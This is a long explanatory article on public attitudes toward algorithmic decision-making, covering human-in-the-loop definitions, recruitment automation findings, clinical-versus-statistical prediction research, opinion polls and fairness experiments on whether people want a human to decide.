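# Do people insist on a human in consequential decisions? The objection to algorithms as sole decision-makers

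## What does it mean to keep a human in a decision?

Employers, universities, banks, courts and public agencies score people with software and use the scores to decide who gets an interview, a place, a loan or parole. Researchers call this algorithmic decision-making. An algorithm here is a computer system that turns information about a person into a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. Some algorithms are short formulas that add up a few weighted answers, and others are machine-learning models that learn their weights from thousands of past cases. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) cites the case of Houston teachers who sued because their school district used an algorithm's score of their performance to end their contracts.

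In surveys, many people say they want a human involved in consequential decisions. But that human could read every file, click "approve" on a list, or look into complaints afterwards, and a person who would be content with one of these roles might be dismayed by another.

### Five ways to handle one application

Take a single application for a job in an insurer's claims department. The company could deal with it in any of these ways:

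| Arrangement | What happens to the application | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A manager reads it and decides. | The manager |
| Human with a score | The manager always reads it and forms a view, and also sees a score from the software. | The manager |
| Human who usually accepts the score | The manager follows the score in most cases and studies only some applications. | The manager, at least on paper |
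| Algorithm with appeal | The software accepts or rejects. A rejected applicant can ask a person to look again. | The software, unless the applicant appeals |
| Algorithm alone | The software accepts or rejects, and no human examines the case before the decision takes effect. | The software |

Except for the one with an appeal, these are close to the versions that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach wrote for an experiment on policing, school admissions and refugee placement. In one version, participants read that the official would always carry out a separate analysis rather than rely on the computer alone. In another, the official would do so only sometimes. The official had the final say in both, so a person can have the authority to decide a case without always examining it independently. Their fully automated version was stricter than the last row of the table, because no human could override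 the computer.

"Human in the loop" commonly means that a person takes part in each case before the decision takes effect, but the term is loose. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest tightening it by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would be made, the person is in the loop. If the decision would be made anyway, but the person could stop or change it, the person is "on the loop". They illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels of an older scale that engineers use to rank systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves, so decisions wait while a manager is at lunch. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts, so decisions can go through while the manager is away.

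An appeal brings a human into the decision only if the rejected applicant asks for one. She must know that an appeal exists and think it worth the trouble. For everyone who doesn't appeal, the algorithm alone makes the decision.

Engineers also speak of keeping a human "out of the loop", and sometimes recommend it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives the example of collision detection, where a person may react too slowly to help. In high-stakes selection, which means choosing among people for something that matters greatly to them, the reasons for leaving humans out are instead volume, cost, and sometimes accuracy. Decisions such as hiring don't have to be made in half a second.

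A manager who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without reading any, is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition but provides no oversight. This is token review, as opposed to meaningful human involvement, which is review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, makes much the same distinction in *Meaningful human involvement*, between a person with real influence over the decision and one who simply applies the system's output.

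### Who looks at the rejections?

Now suppose 500 people apply for the claims job. Software scores them all and forwards 20 to a manager, who considers them and hires one. The company can truthfully tell its applicants that a human makes the final decision.

It has also turned down 499 people. The manager considered 19 of them, and the software rejected the other 480, or 96%, without any human looking at their applications. The company's statement is accurate for the person who got the job and those who came close, but it is misleading for nearly everyone else. An applicant can't tell from the rejection email which group she was in.

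The time it takes to read applications helps explain how a company ends up here. Reading 500 applications at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, a full working week for one vacancy. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment describes a firm that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts and assesses the personality traits of every eligible candidate. At five minutes each, those applications would take one person about 20 weeks to read.

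The ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report, *Recruitment rewired*. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and picked who went forward. The ICO concluded that many were probably making fully automated decisions without realising it. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice looks first at the greens, opens some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Within the same hiring round, the manager exercises judgment on the green candidates but only clicks to confirm the rejection of the red ones.

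The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives another example, very similar to the case of the 500 applicants. A recruitment tool rejects everyone below a pass mark by automatic email and ranks the rest. Managers interview those at the top, then reject the others by hand without considering each application. The ICO counts both sets of rejections as automated, so only the candidates who reach an interview get a decision from a person.

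The ICO's work does not show how common this is. The employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and it did not count how many applications went unread. It does quote a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely, but that survey comes from a company that sells background checks. The ICO's evidence does show that employers can sincerely believe a human makes the decision even when no human decides on most of their applicants.

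Not all of the 480 rejections are a concern. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions about requirements such as the right to work in the country. The ICO considers software that filters on these to be enforcing a fixed rule, not evaluating the person, so there is no decision for a human to take part in. If 80 of the 480 failed such a question, the software judged the remaining 400. The ICO is less willing to accept the defence that people chose the traits and set the weights. Those people made their choices long before anyone applied, so they could not alter the outcome for any particular applicant.

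Binns and Veale (2021) argue in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that automation early in a process can close off outcomes whatever a human does later, and that attention to the last step distracts from the steps before it. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing their article for the online law journal Jotwell, adds that presorting shapes the choice facing the human at the end, and that automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong) makes the sorting hard to undo. Our manager may receive the 20 names in ranked order and never wonder about the twenty-first. It therefore matters where in the process the human sits. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes this in a list of questions recruiters can use to check their systems against European law, asking whether the human comes in after each critical step or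 only at the end.

### Preferring a human, insisting on one, being owed one

People who say that the public "demands" a human may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The first is that people prefer a human, meaning that they would choose to have one involved if all else were equal. The second, stronger claim is that people refuse to do without a human even when having one makes the process slower, more expensive or less accurate. The third is the moral claim that people are owed a human decision whether or not they ask for it.

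Preferences are the easiest to study because pollsters can ask about them directly. Researchers can also run a vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read versions of a story that differ in one feature, such as who decides, and then rate it. After each story, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants how fair the procedure was, how accurate it was likely to be, and whether they would want it for themselves and for the public, all on a seven-point scale. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, and researchers infer from those choices how much weight each feature carries.

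Much of this work is about procedural fairness, meaning how fair people think a decision process is, apart from who wins or loses. An applicant can think the company hired the right person and still feel that it treated her badly. Psychologists study people's perceptions of both how an authority makes decisions, including whether it is neutral and tries to be accurate, and how respectfully it treats people along the way. Computer scientists often mean something else by a fair algorithm, for instance that it makes mistakes at the same rate for men and women. A system could meet that standard even if most applicants thought it was unfair.

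None of these ratings can show that someone would refuse the algorithm. A person who gives the algorithm 4 out of 7 and the human 5 prefers the human, but may well apply for the job either way. To find out whether she insists on a human, researchers have to attach a drawback to that option, such as a longer wait, a fee, a higher chance of error or having to pass up a job, and see whether she still chooses it. Behaviour in the labour market is a poor guide here. An applicant who sits an automated assessment because every large employer in her field requires one has not shown that she accepts it.

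Whether anyone is owed a human in a decision is a moral question that opinion polls cannot settle. A suspect who waives his right to a lawyer still had the right, and a large majority may want something it has no right to. Public attitudes still carry some weight. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach argue that a democratic government should respond to what citizens think of its procedures, and that people who see a procedure as fair are more willing to regard it as legitimate and to comply. That gives officials a reason to keep a human involved where the public wants one, but this reason is weaker than a right because it would lapse if the public changed its mind. Legislators can create a legal right without first settling the moral question, and some have.

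### Being judged is not the same as taking advice

A large body of research on algorithm aversion seems at first to answer the question. Algorithm aversion here means rating an algorithm lower, or using it less, than a human who performs equally well or worse. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises the typical pattern, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own opinion or someone else's, even though they know the algorithm is more accurate and the choice costs them money. The best-known result comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) recounts that people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake.

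But the people in these studies are choosing whose advice to use, as a manager would. A job applicant gets no advice and makes no choice, but could miss out on the job. Langer and Landers (2021), in *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, noted that research had generally started with decision-makers and only later turned to the people affected by decisions, whom they call "second parties", and to onlookers, whom they call "third parties". The attitudes of decision-makers and second parties may differ. A manager might distrust a hiring score because it doesn't take her experience into account, while a 58-year-old applicant who expects a manager to hold his age against him might welcome it. Most people who answer a survey are third parties whom the pollster asks to imagine themselves as second parties.

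Aversion to algorithms is milder and less consistent than the name suggests. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable than responses to the alternative (Cohen's d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to the alternative about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The effect also varied with the domain and with what researchers called the technology. Another 2025 synthesis, described by MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people. It found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for attention to the individual, as in predicting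 a product's sales. These averages cover tasks such as shopping, forecasting and dating artworks, so they do not show how people feel about a machine that rejects them for a job.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have been gathering evidence for some seventy years that on many tasks humans judge no better than formulas, which makes a preference for human judgment harder to defend. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, in which he reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas on questions such as who would stay out of prison on parole. The experts never did better than the formulas when both had the same information.

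Meehl's contrast between clinical and mechanical prediction is about how information is combined, regardless of who gathers it. In *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a formal procedure such as an equation. Either method can use an interviewer's ratings. If a company had managers interview and rate every applicant, then let a formula choose based on those ratings, that would count as mechanical prediction despite all the human contact.

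Later reviews mostly supported Meehl. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock transcribes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about as accurate as the clinician in most of the others. The formula was therefore often better than the clinician, often equal and seldom worse.

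The result also has conditions. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. Predicting whether a new employee will still be there after a year fits that description, but predicting whether she will hold the department together probably doesn't. Most of the formulas in the classic comparisons were simple weighted sums, so an employer can't assume the result holds for a language model that reads CVs.

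Recht's other condition is that predictions are scored only on average. An insurer that hires hundreds of people a year has good reason to care about the average. If a manager insists on overruling a better formula, the insurer will lose good employees and some good applicants will miss out on jobs. But an applicant has only her own case. She may object to the algorithm because she believes a manager would make fewer mistakes, which Meehl's evidence contradicts. Or she may want someone to hear her out and answer for the result, which counting correct predictions doesn't measure.

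## How many people say they want a human to decide?

Very few people say in surveys that an algorithm alone should make consequential decisions. In American polls, the share is below one in ten for hiring, loans, parole, diagnosis and insurance claims. Of those who reject the idea, some would let AI help as long as a person decides, while others, often the larger group, want no AI involved.

Many survey questions don't distinguish people who object to software in decisions such as hiring from people who have other worries about AI. The newest poll is an example. In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, reported that about 8 in 10 US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) connects the result with fears that powerful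 models could escape control and hurt people. Someone with those fears could still be happy for software to sort job applications, but would give the same answer as someone who wants software out of hiring altogether.

A survey can show what people want in an individual case only if it names the decision and offers at least three answers: AI alone, AI with a human, and no AI. Two American surveys from the summer of 2026 did this.

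### Jobs, loans, college places and parole

Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026, for the National AI Opinion Monitor, asking about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final call in these decisions without human supervision, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI should have no part in it.

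Keeping a human in the loop is therefore a middle position, and not the most popular one. For hiring, 34% would allow AI to assist as long as it didn't make the final decision, and 26% would allow the same for parole. At least 45% wanted no AI in parole decisions, far more than the 26% who would let it assist. The three figures for parole add up to less than 90%, so more than a tenth of the sample must have given some other answer or none.

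The survey didn't draw its respondents at random from the population. A market research company recruited them online to fill quotas for age, gender, race and region, and the researchers then weighted the answers to match the country. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but not for traits nobody measured. For example, people who fill in online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people. That would probably make the survey overstate support for AI, so it is unlikely to explain why half of the respondents wanted no AI. It is a better reason to ignore small differences, such as a few points between one decision and another.

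### What changes when more is at stake

The other survey covered only healthcare, but it asked about trivial tasks as well as serious ones. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* reports the answers of 3,488 US adults, surveyed between June 22 and 28, 2026. For each of eight tasks, people could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to AI doing it "if a human does a final review", or not open to AI doing it.

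| Task | AI on its own | AI with a final human review | No AI | Of those open to AI, share who want the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% | 67% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% | 60% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% | 76% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% | 81% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% | 91% |
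| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% | 87% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% | 94% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% | 88% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Of every 100 people, 50 are open to AI making a diagnosis, and 47 of those 50 want a human to review it. For insurance claims, 38 of the 43 who are open to AI want human review, and for translation, 52 of 78 do. Rounding in the published figures could change these shares by about a percentage point. Depending on the task, between 8% and 11% of people chose none of the three answers.

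About as many people choose human review for translation (52%) as for diagnosis (47%), so the last column shouldn't be read as showing that support for a human in the loop grows with the stakes. Support for AI on its own, however, falls from 26% to 3%, and refusal of any AI rises from 12% to 41%. The simplest reading is that, as a task becomes more serious, people who would have left the software unsupervised ask for a reviewer, while others who would have accepted a reviewer no longer want the software. This is an inference, because we can't tell from totals whether individuals would change their answers.

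The stakes don't fully explain the differences either. A misread scan can kill a patient, yet only 26% refuse AI for scans, compared with 46% for insurance claims. This may be because a scan reading informs a doctor, while a claim decision settles what the patient gets. An insurer also saves money when it turns a claim down, so a patient may trust her doctor to want the right answer but doubt that her insurer does. The survey had no question about people's reasons, so we can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

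General dislike of AI can't explain most of the American opposition to its use in insurance claims decisions. Only 12% of adults refuse AI for translation, so at most 12% could have refused it for all eight tasks. At least 34% want no AI in claims decisions but do not reject it for translation. General dislike of AI is nonetheless common, at least in Britain, where King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* reports that 48% of the public would rather avoid AI.

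88% of adults want a person to make a diagnosis or check it, counting both those who want no AI and those who want a human review. For scheduling an appointment, the combined figure is 62%, which is surprisingly high for a task that many clinics already handle online. Paying someone to check every booking would use up much of the software's savings, but the question didn't include this cost.

The phrase "final review" is also vague. A doctor who glanced at the software's diagnosis and clicked "approve" would have carried out a final review, though only a token one. The survey's title, which refers to Americans wanting humans to make the "final calls", goes further than the answer people could choose. Most respondents probably had a real check in mind, but the figures do not show how thorough they wanted it to be.

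### What a question can hide

Suppose the healthcare survey had asked people to choose only between diagnosis by AI alone and diagnosis by AI with human review. The 41% who want no AI would have had to skip the question or choose the answer they disliked less. If they had all chosen human review, 88% would have appeared to favour it. If they had all skipped the question, human review would have received 94% of the remaining answers. A newspaper could have reported either result as showing that about nine in ten Americans want AI to make diagnoses with a doctor checking, when fewer than half do.

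Polls on regulation often assume that companies will use AI. In a survey by the University of Maryland, 79% favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before anyone can use them. The Leadership Conference, an American civil rights coalition, found that 75% of adults want companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that the AI doesn't discriminate. Someone who wants AI kept out of hiring has good reason to support both requirements, because a tested system is better than an untested one, so her support doesn't show that she would accept a tested system.

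In a 2026 Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% said they wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). This is good evidence that people want to be able to reach someone, but weaker evidence about who they want to make decisions, because very different arrangements would satisfy such a right. A benefits office could have a caseworker make every decision, let software decide and allow appeals to a caseworker, or let software decide and have a clerk with no power to change the result answer the phone.

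YouGov (2026) asked British adults whether it was acceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles", without mentioning a human. The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is 'unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 64% found this unacceptable and 26% acceptable. The poll covered 4,926 adults in Great Britain on July 30, according to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*. In the example of the insurer with 500 applicants, software did the narrowing down and rejected 480 people whose applications nobody read. But the word "help" could also describe software used by a manager who reads every application. Some of the 64% may have pictured software rejecting applicants by itself and might accept a sift that a person checked, while others would object to both.

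Poll results also depend on how easily people can avoid taking sides. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans from December 12 to 18, 2022, for its report *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023). TechSpot's *Most people don't want a company AI to do the hiring* gives the sample as 11,004. *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* (2023), which is part of the Pew report, shows that 28% favoured AI reviewing job applications, 41% opposed it and 30% were not sure. The share in favour is almost the same as the 26% in Britain, but far more people in the British poll were opposed and only about 10% took neither side. The countries, dates and wording differ, so the comparison is loose, but much of the apparent gap between the two publics may come from how many people said they didn't know.

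The same thing seems to have happened within the American survey. Asked whether they would want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, 32% of respondents said yes and 66% said no, with hardly anyone undecided. The 32% is close to the 28% who favoured AI reviewing applications, and the 66% is close to the combined share who opposed it or were unsure. Most people without a firm opinion apparently come down against AI when they picture themselves as the applicant. Some who said yes were unenthusiastic. One woman in her 20s said she would apply because she would need the job: "It's not like I have much of a choice."

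The survey also found that 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, while 7% were in favour and 22% were not sure. Only 41% opposed AI reviewing applications, so at least 30% of adults objected to AI making the final decision but not to it reviewing applications. The 41% come closest to the people who told Rutgers that they wanted no AI in hiring, though the earlier survey did not offer that answer.

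Despite opposition to AI making the final hiring decision, 47% of people thought it would do better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, and only 15% thought it would do worse. Opinion was divided on spotting well-qualified people, with 27% expecting AI to do better and 23% worse. But 44% expected it to do worse at seeing potential in applicants who didn't quite fit the job description, while 17% expected it to do better.

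Surveys of job seekers by companies in the recruitment business show milder opposition to AI. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 2,950 active job seekers, as HR Grapevine's *'Making a bad system worse'* (2026) reports. Only 19% wanted less AI in recruitment, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site. This figure isn't directly comparable with the half of Americans who want no AI in such decisions, because wanting less AI than now is different from wanting none. Greenhouse also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its respondents objected to some uses of AI more than others, and the biggest reason they gave for dropping out was AI scoring of pre-recorded videos with no human present.

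*UK jobseekers use AI in applications, but trust humans* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 42% of 739 candidates surveyed by Omni RMS, a British recruitment firm, trusted recruitment led by humans more than recruitment supported by AI. This is well below the 64% who told YouGov that AI sifting was unacceptable, but Omni RMS asked about trust. A candidate who trusted neither employers nor their software would not be among the 42%, yet she might still want a human to make the decision, if only because she could argue with a person.

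### Who is more open to AI?

People with higher incomes accept AI more readily, and this is the most consistent of the group differences. In the 2026 healthcare survey, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI ordering prescription refills, with or without a human review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Responses differed by education and income for all eight tasks. In the 2022 American hiring survey, 38% of people with higher incomes favoured AI reviewing applications, compared with 29% of those with middle incomes and 20% of those with lower incomes. In Britain, 30% of people in middle-class households found AI sifting acceptable, compared with 20% in working-class households.

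None of these surveys shows why better-off people mind these systems less. They may have used the technology more, or may expect to do well under any selection method. Someone who applies for one professional job at a time also has less to fear from an automatic rejection than someone who sends out fifty applications for warehouse work. Whatever the reason, the people who design and buy these systems are likely to come from the groups that mind them least.

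In 2022, 69% of Americans aged 50 and over said they would not want to apply for a job where AI helped with hiring decisions, compared with 63% of younger adults. Women over 50 were the most reluctant, at 73%, and men under 50 the least, at 58%. More recent figures on health suggest that young people are now the warier group. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI would make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while among those aged 65 and over it fell from 33% to 26%. Fortune also reports more concern about the speed of AI development among people under 30 than among those over 60. Neither finding is about who should decide, so it is uncertain whether young people have also become keener on having a human do it.

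Party loyalty affects how Americans feel about AI much more than what they want done about it. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, Rutgers found the reverse, with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Majorities in both parties also considered it important to keep AI under human control, and the Johns Hopkins poll found support across party lines for a legal right to a human. If people wanted a human mainly because their party had taught them to distrust AI, Republican support should be much weaker than it is. However, none of these figures shows how members of each party think a parole case or a loan should be decided, or by whom.

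Attitudes also vary by race, but not in a consistent direction. In the United States, 65% of Asian adults were open to AI having some role in insurance decisions, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. White adults were the most reluctant to apply for jobs where AI was involved in hiring (about 70%, compared with 62% of Black adults). Black adults were about twice as likely as White adults to call racial bias in hiring a major problem (64% compared with 30%). People who expect a human to treat them unfairly have a reason to consider AI, but fewer than half (47%) of Black adults who saw such bias as a problem thought that more use of AI would reduce it, and about 20% thought it would make it worse.

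In a survey of 1,501 US adults in late May 2026, people who use AI every day differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). But 48% of daily users told Rutgers they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. In the Johns Hopkins poll, even the people who viewed AI most positively wanted a legal right to a human.

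In the 2022 hiring survey, 43% of people who had heard a lot about AI in hiring favoured using it to review applications, compared with 21% of those who had heard nothing. But even those who had heard a lot were about evenly divided, and education may explain part of the difference, because graduates were more likely to have heard of the practice. Frequent use doesn't seem to bring much knowledge of AI. In the 2026 survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when shown 12 statements about AI, daily users judged an average of 49% correctly, compared with 48% for all adults.

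Using AI is also different from letting someone else use it on you. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 people for Ohio State University's medical centre, 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that only 42% were open to AI being part of their care. The gap means that at least 9% had used AI for such a decision but weren't open to it in their care. These positions are consistent, because a person can ignore a chatbot's answer about her symptoms but not her clinic's decision about treatment.

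### Has opinion changed?

There is little sign that Americans' objections to AI have faded as more of them have used it, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the only cause. The share who had tried at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Confidence that AI will act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, while the share who said they were angry about AI grew from 19% to 30%.

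The evidence on who should decide is thinner, because nobody seems to have asked the public the same question about hiring or parole over several years. In December 2022, 7% of Americans favoured AI making the final hiring decision, and in 2026 fewer than one in ten would allow it to do so unsupervised. The difference in wording could hide a change of a few points, but not a large swing in AI's favour. The 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when 61% of Americans had heard nothing about employers using AI to hire. Public opposition to giving AI the final say therefore existed before most people had experience of the technology, and it has continued through several years of that experience.

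In healthcare, opinion of AI has cooled on some questions and held steady on others. In the Ohio State poll, openness to AI as part of one's care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, and the share who thought AI could make care more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so a ten-point fall is unlikely to be chance if the earlier poll was of a similar size. Pew Research Center found little change since 2022 in whether Americans expect AI to improve patients' health, although the youngest and oldest adults moved in opposite directions. In 2026, 37% thought it would improve health and 36% thought it would do harm. Support for government testing has also barely changed, at 81% in 2024 and 79% in the latest University of Maryland survey.

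### Outside the United States

Most of these figures come from the United States and a few come from Britain. Coverage of continental Europe and Asia is thin. The chapter on public opinion in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, but it focuses on general feelings about AI, its effect on jobs, trust and regulation, rather than on whether a person should have the final say on decisions such as loans.

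Commercial surveys have wider coverage but are weaker evidence of opinion. TechRadar's *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* describes a survey by a company called Use.AI of 6,731 job seekers in the UK, the US, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. The survey dealt mainly with who had walked out of AI interviews, which depends on whether people can afford to lose the job as well as on what they think of the interviewer.

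The British evidence is a reason not to assume that the American numbers hold in other countries. Britain and the United States share a language, yet measured opposition to AI in sorting applications differs by 23 points between them. Differences in wording and in the number of undecided people could account for much of that gap. American polls also can't show whether people in a country where officials are less trusted, or where jobs are known to go to the well connected, would see an algorithm as the fairer option or as one more tool for the same officials.

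## Is a decision judged fairer when a human takes part?

In most experiments, people judge a decision fairer when a human takes part than when an algorithm makes it alone. The differences are smaller than you would expect from the polls, and in some experiments people judge the algorithm's decision fairer. Adding software to a human decision often does not make it seem less fair, and can make it seem fairer.

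Most of these studies are vignette experiments in which each participant sees and rates only one arrangement, whereas pollsters can ask people to choose among several.

### Policing, school admissions and refugee placement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach study in the most detail how much the human has to do for a decision to be judged fair. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each person read about one arrangement in three settings, with about 400 people assigned to each arrangement.

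In the policing setting, police are considering whether to search everyone in a small area of a city for weapons. A senior officer collects records of past assaults, and then the officer, the algorithm or both predict where violence is likely. In the school setting, an admissions board is in charge, and the prediction is whether an applicant will graduate. In the refugee setting, an immigration officer is in charge, and the prediction is whether a refugee will find work in a particular place. Participants never learned how a case turned out, so they couldn't favour a procedure because they liked its result.

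These are the average fairness ratings, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair):

| Arrangement | All settings | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, plus a human who always analyses the case | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm, plus a human who sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
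| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

In every setting, participants gave the highest ratings to an official who used an algorithm and also analysed every case, and the lowest to the algorithm alone. This suggests they did not simply want as little software as possible, or they would have rated the human alone highest. The official with the algorithm was rated higher than the human alone by half a point in policing, 0.29 in refugee placement and only 0.14 in school admissions, where the difference could easily be chance.

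None of the differences is large. To check how small a difference their experiment could detect, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed that ratings had a standard deviation of 1.55. If that is about right and ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the algorithm alone would have roughly a 60% chance of giving a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the highest-rated arrangement, and about a 55% chance of giving a lower rating than one who read about the human alone.

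All four averages are also above 4, the midpoint of the scale, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people seem to find all four procedures acceptable. But on the same assumptions, between a fifth and a quarter of those who read about the algorithm alone would have rated it 3 or lower. Of the participants, 63% were men, more than three-quarters had a degree, and about half were under 35. Women, older people and people with less education gave lower ratings, so a sample that matched the country would probably have produced lower averages.

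Participants rated an algorithm 4.64 out of 7, yet fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make such decisions unsupervised. This is probably partly because the participants had nothing to compare the algorithm with. A person can find a procedure fair enough when it is the only one shown and still pick a different one from a list. Zehnle and colleagues argue that consumer resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and the same could be true of acceptance. Both kinds of question are useful, because a job applicant usually goes through just one process, so the single rating may be closer to how she would feel about it, while a poll with several options is closer to what she would vote for.

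### How much does the human have to do?

The four arrangements also roughly indicate which part of the human's role people value. Adding an official who could overrule the algorithm and sometimes analysed a case raised the average rating by 0.20. Having the official analyse every case raised it by another 0.36. Participants therefore seem to have valued the official's analysis more than the power to overrule. That power may account for even less than 0.20, because the official who gained it also analysed some cases.

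On average across the three settings, people rated an official who only sometimes analysed a case about the same as a human deciding alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach take this as a sign that the public will accept a fair amount of delegation. But in school admissions, the setting closest to hiring, that official scored 0.29 lower than the human alone, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. This result is more relevant than the average to an employer whose managers have the final say but open few of the files.

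Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that the best-rated arrangement saves no labour, because the official does all the work he would have done without the algorithm and then considers its prediction as well. Nobody told the participants about this drawback.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used participants' accuracy ratings to test whether people rate the algorithm alone as less fair only because they expect it to make more mistakes. The official who always analysed the case scored highest, at 5.2 out of 7, followed by the official who sometimes did (5.01), the human alone (4.90) and the algorithm alone (4.83). The last two were too close to tell apart, so participants saw no great difference in accuracy between people and formulas. Meehl's successors have usually found that formulas do at least as well as people.

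When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for these expectations, the penalty for the algorithm alone stayed about the same, but the official who always analysed the case lost most of the advantage over the human alone. People apparently liked combining the two largely because they expected better predictions, but disliked the algorithm alone for some other reason.

This evidence is only suggestive. Participants estimated accuracy themselves, right after rating fairness, so someone who disliked a procedure may have given it a lower accuracy estimate to match. In a stronger test, researchers would tell participants how accurate each procedure is and vary that figure at random.

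### Budgets, child protection and hiring

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, studied legitimacy, which is roughly whether people regard a decision as proper and deserving of support. In April 2019, 572 volunteers from a German online panel read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, as they do now. In another an algorithm decided alone, and in a third the algorithm proposed a budget that politicians then passed. Every version came with the same pie chart of spending.

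Participants found the process just as fair and appropriate as the existing one when politicians passed the algorithm's proposal, and they were just as willing to accept the budget. When the algorithm decided alone, both measures, based on answers on a five-point scale, were about 0.35 lower. The budget was identical in every version, so people were less willing to accept the same spending when software decided it.

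Participants thought citizens like them would have less say if politicians chose from an algorithm's suggestions than they have under the existing process in Brussels. Asked whether such citizens could take part in the decision and influence it, they rated the existing process only 1.90 out of 5 on average, but this was still 0.26 higher than the combined process and 0.49 higher than the algorithm alone.

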